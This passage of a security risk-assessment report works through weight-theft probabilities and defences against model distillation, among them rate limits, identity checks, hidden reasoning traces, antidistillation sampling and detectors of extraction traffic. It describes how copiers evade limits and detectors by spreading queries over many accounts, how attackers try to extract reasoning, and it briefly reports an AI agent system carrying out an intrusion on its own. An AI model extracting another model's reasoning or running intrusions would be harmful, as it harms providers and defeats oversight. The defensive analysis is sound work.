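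$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 30 company-years and no thefts, the upper limit is 3/30, or about 10 per cent a year, which is 20 times the example firm's estimate of 0.5 per cent. The firm's estimate could still be right, because at that rate 30 company-years would pass without a theft 86 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent a year, the same would happen 22 per cent of the time, so the record doesn't rule out that rate either. To bring the upper limit down to 0.5 per cent, the industry would need 600 company-years without a theft.

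The calculation also assumes that every theft becomes public. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglaries. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10 per cent respond, the same answer is much weaker evidence.

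If only a fraction $d$ of thefts becomes public, the limit rises to

$$\lambda=\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If half of all thefts become public, 30 company-years with no publicly known theft are consistent with a rate of up to 20 per cent a year. If only one in ten becomes public, the upper limit is an average of one theft per company per year, so the record rules out almost nothing. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes how drug-safety analysts sometimes multiply observed cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting. Multiplying zero cases by ten still gives zero, so when no thefts are known, the correction has to be applied to the upper limit.

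Companies sometimes keep security incidents to themselves. In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the company told its staff and board that April but not the public, reasoning that no customer or partner data had been stolen and that the intruder seemed to have no government ties. The public learned of it from press reports the following year. A thief who copied model weights for private use would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might never learn of the theft.

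Including the two leaks raises the estimate considerably, to 6.7 per cent a year (two events in 30 company-years), with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.8 to 24 per cent. Whether the assessor counts leaks by authorised recipients therefore affects the estimate more than any refinement of the statistics.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. The German broadcaster DW reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. If such systems make skilled attacks cheap, the rate could rise sharply, and data from 2021 would then understate the risk.

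### Expected loss at the example firm

Since the record can't confirm the firm's 0.5 per cent, the team has to build the figure from smaller judgements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), written for attacks that AI makes easier, divides a risk into the number of attempts, the chance that each necessary step succeeds, and the damage. The firm might expect two serious attempts a year. It might give an attacker a 10 per cent chance of entering the network, then a 25 per cent chance of reaching the weights, and then a 10 per cent chance of getting the file out unnoticed:

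$$2\times0.10\times0.25\times0.10=0.005$$

This is the 0.5 per cent, and the four numbers behind it are easier to discuss than the result. An engineer may know, for example, that 25 per cent is far too low because a backup of the weights is on an ordinary file server. Errors in the four numbers also multiply, so if each is too low by a factor of 1.8, the result is too low by a factor of more than ten.

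The next table shows what a tenfold error would do to each expected loss:

| Threat | Chance per year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year | If the chance is ten times lower | If it is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by query | 20% | $0.5 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1 million (two copies a year) |
| Insider leak of customer data | 2% | $10 million | $200,000 | $20,000 | $2 million |
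| Theft of weights | 0.5% | $20 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |

The insider leak ranks first on the original figures. However, 30 company-years without a theft cannot rule out a 5 per cent chance of weight theft. If that is the true chance, weight theft ranks first, with an expected loss five times that of the leak. If instead the chance of a leak is only 0.2 per cent, the leak ranks last.

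The choice of whom to count can affect the result nearly as much. Suppose the 2 per cent covers 42 people: the firm's 12 log readers and 30 outside support workers. The rate is then one leak a year for every 2,100 people. An assessor who used the same rate but forgot the support workers would put the chance of a leak at about 0.6 per cent and the expected loss at $57,000, below both other threats.

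Uncertainty can also raise the expected loss. If the team thinks that 0.05, 0.5 and 5 per cent are equally plausible chances of weight theft, the average is 1.85 per cent, and the expected loss is $370,000 instead of $100,000. The high estimate raises the average much more than the low one reduces it. A team that uses only its middle guess will therefore tend to understate the threats it knows least about.

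Expected losses also don't show how differently the firm's managers would experience the three threats. Copying and weight theft each cost an average of $100,000 a year. Over ten years, the firm should expect about two episodes of copying, costing $1 million in total. In that time, it has a 95 per cent chance of losing nothing to weight theft and a 5 per cent chance of losing $20 million or more. If it has $15 million in reserves, it could survive one insider leak but not one theft of its weights.

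Simulation can show the whole range of outcomes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends collecting experts' estimates with their uncertainty, then repeatedly drawing random values from them to see how the total varies. Even with the firm's fixed estimates, and assuming that the threats are independent, a simulation of 10,000 years would show no loss in about 7,800 years and a loss of at least $10 million in about 250. Over a decade, the chance of at least one loss that large is 22 per cent, which the board may well not consider "low likelihood".

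The team can use the same model to consider spending on controls. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) treats a control as reducing either how often a loss happens or how large it is. For example, keeping conversation logs for 15 days instead of 30 may leave the chance of a leak unchanged but halve the number of conversations an insider can take at once. The cost of a leak will probably fall by less than half, because investigations and legal advice cost about the same for a smaller leak.

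### Why the ratings differ between companies

The example firm falls between the largest developers and the many small companies that build on someone else's model. The same label would mislead each of them in a different way.

| Threat | Frontier developer | Example firm | Small company renting a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by query | Already happening; cost disputed | Occasional; modest cost | Mostly the provider's loss |
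| Theft of weights | Chance poorly known; harm extends beyond the company | Rare; could exceed the firm's reserves | Not applicable |
| Insider leak of customer data | Likely within a few years if many people have access | Rare; very costly | Rare; could close the company |

The campaigns of 2026 have made copying a model through queries a likely threat for a frontier developer, but its impact is still disputed. A rating of "high likelihood, uncertain impact" would fit this evidence.

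Weight theft at such a developer could also harm people who are not its customers, if someone misuses the model on a large scale without its safeguards. The developer might never pay for that harm, so an expected loss based only on its own costs would understate the loss to society. When *AI Security Priorities* asked experts to rank areas of work by importance, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets came first, and better sharing of incident reports came second. Such sharing would also help replace guesses about frequency with data.

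Insider theft at a large developer is easier to estimate, since the developer can at least count the people with access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* divides insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. It suggests reporting on staff vetting and past security violations for motive, and on how many people have each level of access for opportunity. At the example firm's rate of one leak a year per 2,100 people, a developer where 1,000 employees and contractors can read customer data should expect a leak about every two years. Better controls may well make its true rate lower, but Linwei Ding's conviction shows that insider theft happens at such companies.

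A small company that rents its model should mark weight theft as not applicable, because a "low" rating would suggest a risk it doesn't have. If an outsider copies its chatbot's behaviour, most of what the outsider gains comes from the provider's model, though losing carefully written system instructions may be a real loss to the company.

Customer data is the asset this company needs to protect. Suppose it has eight employees, all of whom can read every customer's records, and annual revenue of $3 million. At the same rate per person, the chance of a leak is about 0.4 per cent a year. If a leak would cost $1.5 million, the expected loss is less than $6,000 a year. That would hardly justify buying any security product, even though a single leak would cost the company half a year's revenue.

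## Setting rate limits and restricting what answers reveal

A provider can make copying harder by giving each customer fewer answers, or by making each answer less useful as training material. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that what a model trained on another model's outputs can do depends partly on how many outputs the copier gets and on the computing power available for training. Both approaches also affect customers who are not copying anything, so a provider has to weigh the protection against the disruption to their work.

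### What a rate limit counts

When a request arrives, the server looks up how many requests the account has sent in the current minute and the current day. If either count has reached its limit, the server returns an error, and the customer's software has to try again later. Providers usually count tokens too, because a request can be anywhere from ten words to a whole book.

A per-minute limit mainly protects the servers from sudden bursts and still allows many requests over a longer period. At 60 requests a minute, an account can send 86,400 a day, about 2,300 times as many as the example firm's average customer. A daily or monthly limit restricts the total, and the firm should apply it to the account rather than to each key, because one customer may hold several keys. Token limits alone aren't enough. A copier who uses the firm's model to grade a student model's answers may get back only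 a digit or two each time, so a cap on output tokens would hardly slow the grading.

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February involved about 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts. A single account sending 60 requests a minute without a break would need

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{60\times60\times24}\approx185\text{ days}$$

By then the provider would probably have released a better model. If the same volume were spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account would need only about 670 exchanges. An ordinary rate limit would allow an account to complete these in 11 minutes at the full rate, or in 18 days at the pace of the example firm's average customer.

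A much lower limit doesn't solve the problem, because it would also restrict ordinary customers. If an attacker used 24,000 accounts to collect 16 million exchanges, the provider would have to limit each account to about 22 requests a day to make the collection take 30 days. The example firm's average customer sends 37 requests a day, which is already over that limit.

### Choosing a limit from honest use

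A firm should set its limit by looking at how much honest customers use the product. The average is a poor guide because a few customers usually account for much of the traffic. Suppose the example firm sorts its 40,000 accounts by how many requests they send on a typical day:

| Accounts | Requests per account | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 least active | Under 8 | 3 | 60,000 |
| Next 16,000 | 8 to 60 | 24 | 384,000 |
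| Next 3,600 | 60 to 400 | 140 | 504,000 |
| Next 360 | 400 to 2,500 | 900 | 324,000 |
| 40 most active | Over 2,500 | 5,700 | 228,000 |

Ninety per cent of accounts send fewer than 60 requests a day, but the busiest 1 per cent send 37 per cent of all requests. A limit that affects very few accounts can therefore block many legitimate requests.

Now suppose a copier wants 20,000 answers, the number that closed 80 per cent of the gap in the firm's imagined test of its own exposure. The next table compares three daily limits:

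| Daily limit | Honest accounts above it | Honest requests refused | Time for one copying account | Time for 30 copying accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4,000 | 54% | 333 days | 11 days |
| 400 | 400 | 26% | 50 days | Under 2 days |
| 2,500 | 40 | 9% | 8 days | Under a day |

A limit of 400 requests a day would hold a single account back for seven weeks, but it would refuse a quarter of honest requests and barely delay someone with 30 accounts. That person could also make each account imitate an average customer and finish in 18 days without exceeding any of the three limits. Limits help even less against a copier who needs only a thousand examples, which one account can collect in two and a half days at 400 requests a day. Zhao and colleagues warn that as copying methods need fewer queries, a copier may finish before any defence takes effect.

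A daily limit based on typical days can also block a customer's requests when they matter most. The firm's customers process invoices, so an accountant who sends 20 requests on most days may send 600 at the end of the month. The firm would do better to set a loose daily limit based on each account's busiest day and combine it with a tighter monthly limit.

The 40 most active accounts are probably among the firm's best customers. If a nightly job stops at request 2,500 with half the invoices unprocessed, the customer may have to rebuild its software around the limit or move to a competitor. Firms usually grant higher limits on request, once they know who the customer is and what the job is for. A high limit also makes an account more useful to a copier, who may try to buy or steal its key, so the firm should still cap the account's requests.

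### Spending tiers and identity checks

Many providers use spending tiers, which start new accounts on low limits and raise them as the customer spends more. These tiers slow down anyone who opens an account to collect answers immediately. NSA, CISA and FBI also say providers should watch for maximum usage from new accounts. A copier can still get around the low limits by paying to move up over time or by using many accounts.

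How much this costs the copier depends on the price of an account. If the copier wants $V$ answers in $D$ days and each account may send $L$ requests a day, the number of accounts needed is

$$n=\frac{V}{L\,D}$$

and the total cost is

$$C=n\,c+V\,a$$

where $c$ is the cost of getting one account and $a$ is the price of one answer.

Suppose the example firm allows new accounts 50 requests a day, and the copier wants 20,000 answers in ten days. The copier then needs 40 accounts. At five cents each, the answers cost $1,000. If an account requires only an email address and costs $2 to set up, the accounts add $80. If the firm checks identity documents or company registrations, each false account might cost perhaps $200, and the accounts add $8,000. But if the firm let new accounts send 400 requests a day and the copier could wait a month, two accounts would be enough, and the same check would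 add only $400. Identity checks and low starting limits therefore work much better together than separately.

The difference is greater on a larger scale. At 50 requests a day for ten days, collecting 16 million answers would take 32,000 accounts. The answers would cost $800,000, and the accounts would cost $6.4 million at $200 each. The copier would also have to find 32,000 people or companies whose documents pass the check. Copying would still be possible. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, describes OpenAI's own aim in similarly modest terms, as making copiers collect less material, more slowly and at a higher cost.

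An identity check confirms who opened an account, which may not be the person using it. The American agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", and services that pass on requests to many providers while hiding details about the user. A provider might verify a reseller's identity and still know nothing about the reseller's customers.

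OpenAI has tried to close this gap through its terms. Since 20 November 2026, anyone who runs a service that connects third parties directly to its models has needed prior review and approval, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Companies that only build the models into features of their own apps are exempt. The new terms also ban using the models to create training data, set tasks or grade answers for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. These rules won't stop resellers who already ignore the terms, but they give OpenAI a clear reason to cut them off.

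Checks also put off honest customers. A student may have no company registration, and some people will not send a passport scan to try out a chatbot. Storing the documents creates a new risk for the firm. At Coinbase, bribed support workers copied images of identity documents, among other records. The firm can reduce this risk by having a specialised service check the documents and keeping only the result itself.

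The firm also needs to add up usage across accounts that appear to belong to the same customer. Suppose the copier has 30 accounts, each with a limit of 400 requests a day, and the firm links 25 of them. If those 25 share one limit of 400 and the other five keep their own, the copier's daily total falls from 12,000 to 2,400, and collecting 20,000 answers takes more than eight days instead of less than two. Linking all 30 would raise that to 50 days. But people can share an office network or a payment card without working together, so the firm could wrongly make 25 small businesses in the same building share one limit.

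Someone inside the company can copy the weights without sending the model any requests, so this kind of theft calls for a different control, an egress cap, which limits how much data can leave the network.

### Withholding logits and reasoning

Withholding logits is the least disruptive restriction on answers. It prevents recovery of a model's last layer and removes the probabilities that would let a student model learn more from each answer. Customers who only read the text will notice no difference, but developers who use log-probabilities to estimate a model's confidence will lose a useful tool. A provider can restore log-probabilities for verified customers who ask for them, preferably without logit bias.

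Hiding the reasoning trace is more controversial, because the trace is valuable to honest customers and copiers alike. OpenAI's comparison of students trained on full traces and on summaries gives an idea of how much a copier loses. 日本時事新聞 reports the students' scores on two security tests, before and after the light round of reinforcement learning:

| Test | Summaries, before | Full traces, before | Summaries, after | Full traces, after |
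|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% | 38.4% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in widely used software. After a little reinforcement learning, the advantage of training on full traces narrowed on one test and widened on the other, so the extra training did not remove it. Still, the student models trained on summaries reached 73 and 80 per cent of the scores of those trained on full traces.

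These scores come from runs in which the students could use up to about 520,000 reasoning tokens. When OpenAI limited them to about 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench than the one trained on full traces, with 18.0 per cent against 13.6. Training on full traces may have taught the second student to reason at too great a length to finish within the lower limit. Hiding traces therefore hinders a copier who wants a model that reasons at length more than one who wants a quick, cheap assistant.

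Javaheri and colleagues worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, which all return summaries of their reasoning, and found that student models made up the difference after reinforcement learning. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if its output still conveys the approximate reasoning. A provider could leave more out, but that would also hurt honest users. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all its steps, as does someone who wants to train a model on proofs.

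Hiding traces also works only if customers can't get the model to reveal them, which is what the operators of the campaign against OpenAI that began in July were trying to do. To measure its resistance, OpenAI had six AI models play the attacker. They changed their approach in response to what the target did, and they could see only what an outside user sees. 日本時事新聞 reports these average success rates:

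| What the attackers tried to obtain | GPT-6 Astra, with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If an attacker sent 16,000 prompts in two days, the rate OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July, a success rate of 54 per cent would yield about 8,600 pieces of reasoning, and 0.2 per cent would yield 32. That is a very large improvement, even if real attackers prove more inventive than the six models. The test doesn't show which change caused it, because the two versions differ in both the model and the defences. Its results are also averages, and a provider should worry most about the attacker that did best. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating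 the test on that model would help separate the two causes.

OpenAI's new defences include training the model to refuse requests for its reasoning while still explaining its answers normally. Separate classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check incoming requests and outgoing answers, including anything the model sends to outside tools. The API also discards stored reasoning if anything earlier in the conversation has changed.

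This last measure affects honest developers most, because many of them shorten long conversations to save money. If their software replaces old messages with a summary or trims a tool's output, the model loses the reasoning that came after the changed text. It then has to work the problem out again, which takes more tokens and time and may produce a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without editing it, or to shorten it with OpenAI's own tool, which keeps the later reasoning.

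Anthropic introduced similar classifiers in October and says they wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. At the example firm's traffic, that rate could mean up to 1,500 wrongly blocked requests a day. Anthropic also acknowledged that it charges for blocked requests and had asked some developers to change their software. OpenAI did not publish a figure for wrongly blocked requests, so we can't compare its success in stopping attackers with the disruption to legitimate users.

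O'Shei objects that customers pay for the trace and rely on it to spot faulty automation, and this objection applies even when the classifiers make no mistakes. He argues that without the trace, a faulty agent runs longer before anyone notices, and a developer may find out only after it has done something destructive. He accepts that traces are not always reliable. The objection is strongest for software that acts on its own, such as an agent that can pay invoices or delete files. A good summary may be enough for someone who asks a question and reads the reply. A provider could show full traces to verified customers who run autonomous agents, though each of those customers would then hold the training material the provider wants to protect.

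### Altering answers to spoil them as training data

A provider can also change the answers themselves, so that a student learns less from them. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and others proposed in 2025, does this while the model is choosing its next token. The server estimates how much each candidate token would harm a student that trained on it, and then makes the more harmful tokens more likely. In simplified form, it replaces each logit $z_i$ with

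$$\tilde z_i=z_i+\lambda h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the estimated harm to the student and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Since the provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, it calculates the harm with a stand-in student of its own.

Three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second token has an estimated harm of 1, the others have none and $\lambda$ is 1, the second logit rises to 2, and the first two tokens each have a probability of 0.47. A customer will hardly notice the change if those two tokens are synonyms, but if they are digits in a tax calculation, the model will get the answer wrong much more often.

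Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths, using a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion. The three settings lowered the teacher's own performance on mathematics problems by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. Students trained on the altered answers did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, however, the students from the two weaker settings nearly matched a student trained on unaltered answers, and they did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The strongest setting had a lasting effect, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. The researchers doubt that a provider would accept even the 10 per cent loss. Commercial models are far larger than these and may behave differently, but the results give little reason to degrade every customer's answers.

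Hartman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, adds that altered reasoning often contains garbled sentences and repetition, even when the final answer is correct. These flaws make users trust the model less and help a copier recognise the altered text and leave it out of the training data. Hartman instead removes sentences that strongly influence the model's answer but whose content appears elsewhere in the trace. The remaining text stays readable, and the teacher performs as well as before. In tests with two teachers and four small students, the method consistently made distillation less effective. But given Javaheri and colleagues' findings, a provider should also want to see how such students perform after reinforcement learning.

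A provider can alter answers only for accounts it suspects of copying its model. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts so that the copier gains less. Most customers would still get normal answers, and a copier who trains on spoiled data might waste weeks of computing time before finding out. A copier whose account is blocked, by contrast, knows at once to move to another.

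Giving suspected accounts altered answers will harm some innocent customers. In the example firm, 200 honest customers would get worse answers if it wrongly suspected one account in 200. A blocked customer knows that something is wrong and can complain, but a customer who receives a subtly altered answer may file a tax return based on it. If that customer suffers a loss, the provider could struggle to justify in court why it charged for a service it had deliberately made worse.

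The same advisory reports that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, which is evidence against its own recommendation. If so, the companies may find and discard the altered answers, while an honest customer without such checks relies on them. A provider can instead lower a suspected account's rate limit or ask for proof of identity. If the suspicion is wrong, this would still annoy an honest customer without misleading them.

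### Making answers from different accounts less varied

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* by leaving the model's probabilities alone and changing only the random numbers the server uses to pick tokens. For each token, the server draws a number between 0 and 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a number below 0.67 selects the first, a number between 0.67 and 0.91 selects the second, and a higher one selects the third. A starting value called a seed determines the whole sequence of draws.

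Normally each request gets its own random seed. Under the new method, LADS, the server sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions in each group an account has asked. The group and the count determine the seed. Every account's third question about overdue invoices therefore uses the same random numbers. Each customer still gets answers with the usual probabilities, and one answer does not affect the next. But if two accounts ask the same question when their counts for that group are equal, they get the same answer.

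A copier with many accounts ends up with many duplicates. To estimate a probability of 0.67 to within about 0.01, a copier needs about 2,200 independent samples, which 100 accounts could collect with 22 requests each. Under LADS, all 100 accounts receive the same 22 samples, and the error grows to about 0.1. In this simplest case, with $K$ accounts sending $T$ requests each, Diao and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the student's error shrinks in proportion to

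$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

so extra accounts no longer help. When the questions fall into $N$ groups, the main term becomes $1/\sqrt{NT}$. The method therefore works best against a copier who uses many accounts to ask about few topics. If the 30 accounts in the earlier example asked about only five kinds of invoice problem, this term would be about 2.4 times as large as without LADS. A copier who wanted a general chatbot would ask about thousands of topics, and the protection would be much weaker.

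The researchers trained three small students on answers from a much larger Qwen model. They asked each question in ten different wordings, and gave questions in the same group the same seed only 70 per cent of the time, because a real system would sort some questions wrongly. GSM8K and MATH are collections of mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming:

| Student and test | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers | Share of the gain lost |
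|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The students improved by between a fifth and nearly half less than they otherwise would have, while a customer with one account saw no loss of quality. That is a better trade-off than antidistillation sampling offers, but every student still improved considerably. These students also had no reinforcement learning after distillation, the stage at which the weaker settings of antidistillation sampling stopped working. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a copier could weaken the method by adapting to it.

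In a separate experiment with image models, the method's effect depended heavily on its strength. The researchers spread a million requests over 50 accounts and scored the student's images, with lower scores being better. With every request sorted correctly and the random numbers fully shared, the score worsened from 8.5 to 29.8. With weaker sharing and more sorting errors, it worsened only to 9.2.

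Some honest customers, such as academic groups that evaluate models on a large scale, use several accounts to ask similar questions. Under LADS, they would see less variety in the answers than the model really produces. Diao and colleagues suggest giving such users approved access without the shared random numbers. The provider would first have to verify who they are.

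## Monitoring customer traffic and acting on what it shows

A provider has to work out which customers might be copying its model before it can ask them for identity documents or make linked accounts share one rate limit. Most of the evidence is in the traffic, but a single request rarely reveals anything.

### Why single requests look innocent

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it saw repeatedly in the campaigns it disclosed in February. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. An ordinary business customer might send the same request. The pattern became clear only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

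The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common method of adversarial distillation also has harmless uses. A software company may ask a model to grade a thousand answers to test its own help-desk chatbot, and a rival may send the same thousand requests, word for word, to train a competing model.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested two existing methods that give each query its own suspicion score. A useful method would nearly always score a randomly chosen extraction query higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. One method did so 49.5 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, and the other did so 70.1 per cent of the time.

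### Comparing groups of queries

The best-known early detector, PRADA, examines a customer's queries together. Juuti and others published it in 2019, when most extraction research concerned image classifiers. PRADA measures how far each new query is from the customer's most similar earlier one. For honest customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but the artificial images that attackers used at the time produced a different distribution. In its original tests, PRADA detected every extraction attack known at the time, with no false alarms.

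The original procedure does not work as well on text. When Liu and colleagues applied it to language queries, it flagged 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49.0 per cent of attackers.

Their own detector compares a whole batch of recent queries, called a window, with past honest traffic. A small language model first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A function called a kernel then scores how alike two embeddings $x$ and $y$ are:

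$$k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The score is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. The detector averages the scores for four widths, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of $\sigma$.

If $X$ is a set of $m$ honest queries and $Y$ is the incoming window of $n$ queries, the detector calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

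$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The formula adds the average similarity within each set of queries and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If honest queries have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another, comparing two sets of honest traffic gives 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. A copier's queries are more repetitive, so their average similarity might be 0.70 to one another and only 0.35 to honest queries. Comparing the copier's queries with honest traffic then gives 0.40 + 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.40.

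Diluting the attack weakens this signal quickly. If a fraction $\rho$ of the window comes from the copier, the expected result is $\rho^2$ times the result for a pure attack. At 10 per cent it falls from 0.40 to 0.004, and at 5 per cent to 0.001. Random variation between windows is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so when the copier's share halves, the provider needs windows about four times as large to detect the attack equally well.

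Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold without any examples of attacks. They compared pairs of honest windows 1,000 times and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. The measured false-positive rate was much lower than the 5 per cent this might suggest, probably because the detector compares each incoming window with 20 honest samples and averages the scores, and the average varies less than a single comparison does.

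### How well the detector works

The test used fourteen pairs of attack and honest traffic. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods, including those of Krishna and colleagues and of Birch and colleagues, and covered medical questions, reading tests, and sentences derived from Wikipedia. The honest queries came from sources such as film reviews, news articles, and real chatbot conversations about medicine. Each window held 1,500 queries.

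The table compares the MMD detector with adapted versions of two older methods. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the average honest query, relative to how much honest queries normally vary. The last column uses each false-positive rate to estimate daily false alarms at the example firm, whose 1.5 million requests a day fill 1,000 windows.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Detects 5% attack traffic | Detects 10% | Detects a pure attack | False alarms a day at the firm |
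|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% | 142 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% | 73 |

Mahalanobis distance is the most sensitive of the three to heavily diluted attacks, but it would bury the firm's analysts in false alarms.

Detection depends heavily on window size, as the arithmetic suggests. On five of the pairs, windows of 100 queries revealed a 10 per cent attack only 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for windows of 1,500. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection of 5 per cent attacks from 74.4 to 83.6 per cent, but it also raised false positives from zero to 1.6 per cent, which would mean 16 false alarms a day at the firm.

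Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted their queries to evade the detector, but only on the task of judging whether film reviews are positive. When attacks made up 5 per cent of traffic, the detection rate fell from 84 per cent to 70 or 78 per cent, depending on the attacker's approach. At 10 per cent or more, the detector still caught every attack. The adapted queries also made worse training data, reducing the copies' accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the researchers say that stronger attackers might preserve more of the copy's quality.

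The honest traffic used for calibration may already contain a copier's queries. With 1 per cent contamination, detection of windows in which 5 per cent of the queries were attacks fell from 59.7 to 31.0 per cent. With 5 per cent contamination, the detector flagged almost none of those windows but 62.7 per cent of honest ones, because it had learned to treat the mixture as normal. A provider that starts monitoring during a campaign could therefore calibrate the detector to ignore it. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from trusted traffic and recalibrating regularly, since honest customers' habits change.

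### What an alarm means at the example firm

Suppose that on a typical day, one of the firm's 1,000 windows contains 10 per cent attack traffic and the other 999 are honest. The detector catches the bad window 93.7 per cent of the time and raises about three false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.937}{0.937+999\times0.003}\approx24\%$$

Roughly one alarm in four is real. With Mahalanobis distance, about one in 170 would be. If each alarm takes half an hour to review, one analyst can review four alarms a day in two hours, but 143 a day would take nine full-time analysts.

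The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If ten windows a day contained copying, about three alarms in four would be real. In a year without any copying, the firm would investigate about 1,100 alarms, all of them false. An assessor told that a detector is "99.7 per cent accurate on honest traffic" should ask how many windows it checks and how many attacks the firm expects.

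The 0.3 per cent false-alarm rate is uncertain. It rests on about six false alarms in 2,100 honest windows, and the rate reached 1.7 per cent with other embedding models. The researchers tested on honest queries held out from calibration, but both sets came from the same sources. A real customer's requests are much less varied than the firm's traffic as a whole. A chain of dental clinics that asks only about dental invoices could look like an attacker day after day, so the firm should compare established accounts with their own history or with similar businesses.

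How the firm divides its traffic matters even more. If it groups requests into windows in order of arrival, each window covers 86 seconds and may include more than a thousand customers. A copier who spreads 20,000 requests evenly over ten days would put two in each window. These would make up 0.13 per cent of the traffic, far too little for the detector to pick up.

Giving each account its own windows removes this dilution, but the average account takes 40 days to send 1,500 requests. A copier who needs only 1,000 examples would finish in 27 days, before the first window was full. The firm can fill windows faster by pooling accounts it suspects of belonging together, and the pool doesn't have to be accurate. If 30 accounts in a pool of 300 are copying, and all 300 send requests at the average pace, the pool fills more than seven windows a day, each with 10 per cent attack traffic.

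### Linking accounts

In its report on adversarial distillation, CNAS describes four kinds of signal that help a provider find such groups. Prompt signals cover what the customer asks for and what the model returns. Identity signals include the account's age, email address and payment details. Network signals show where a request comes from and whether that matches the address the customer gave. Behavioural signals are patterns that emerge over time, such as the same prompt template in many accounts or a sudden move to a newly released model.

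Anthropic noticed that accounts in DeepSeek's traffic shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. In another case, a reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers.

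No single signal proves much, but several together can. Suppose one account in 1,000 at the example firm belongs to a copier. Copiers' accounts might be 20 times as likely as honest ones to share a payment card with a stranger, 10 times as likely to send requests in step with other accounts, and 5 times as likely to use a suspicious network. If these signals are independent, an account that shows all three has its odds of belonging to a copier multiplied by

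$$20\times10\times5=1{,}000$$

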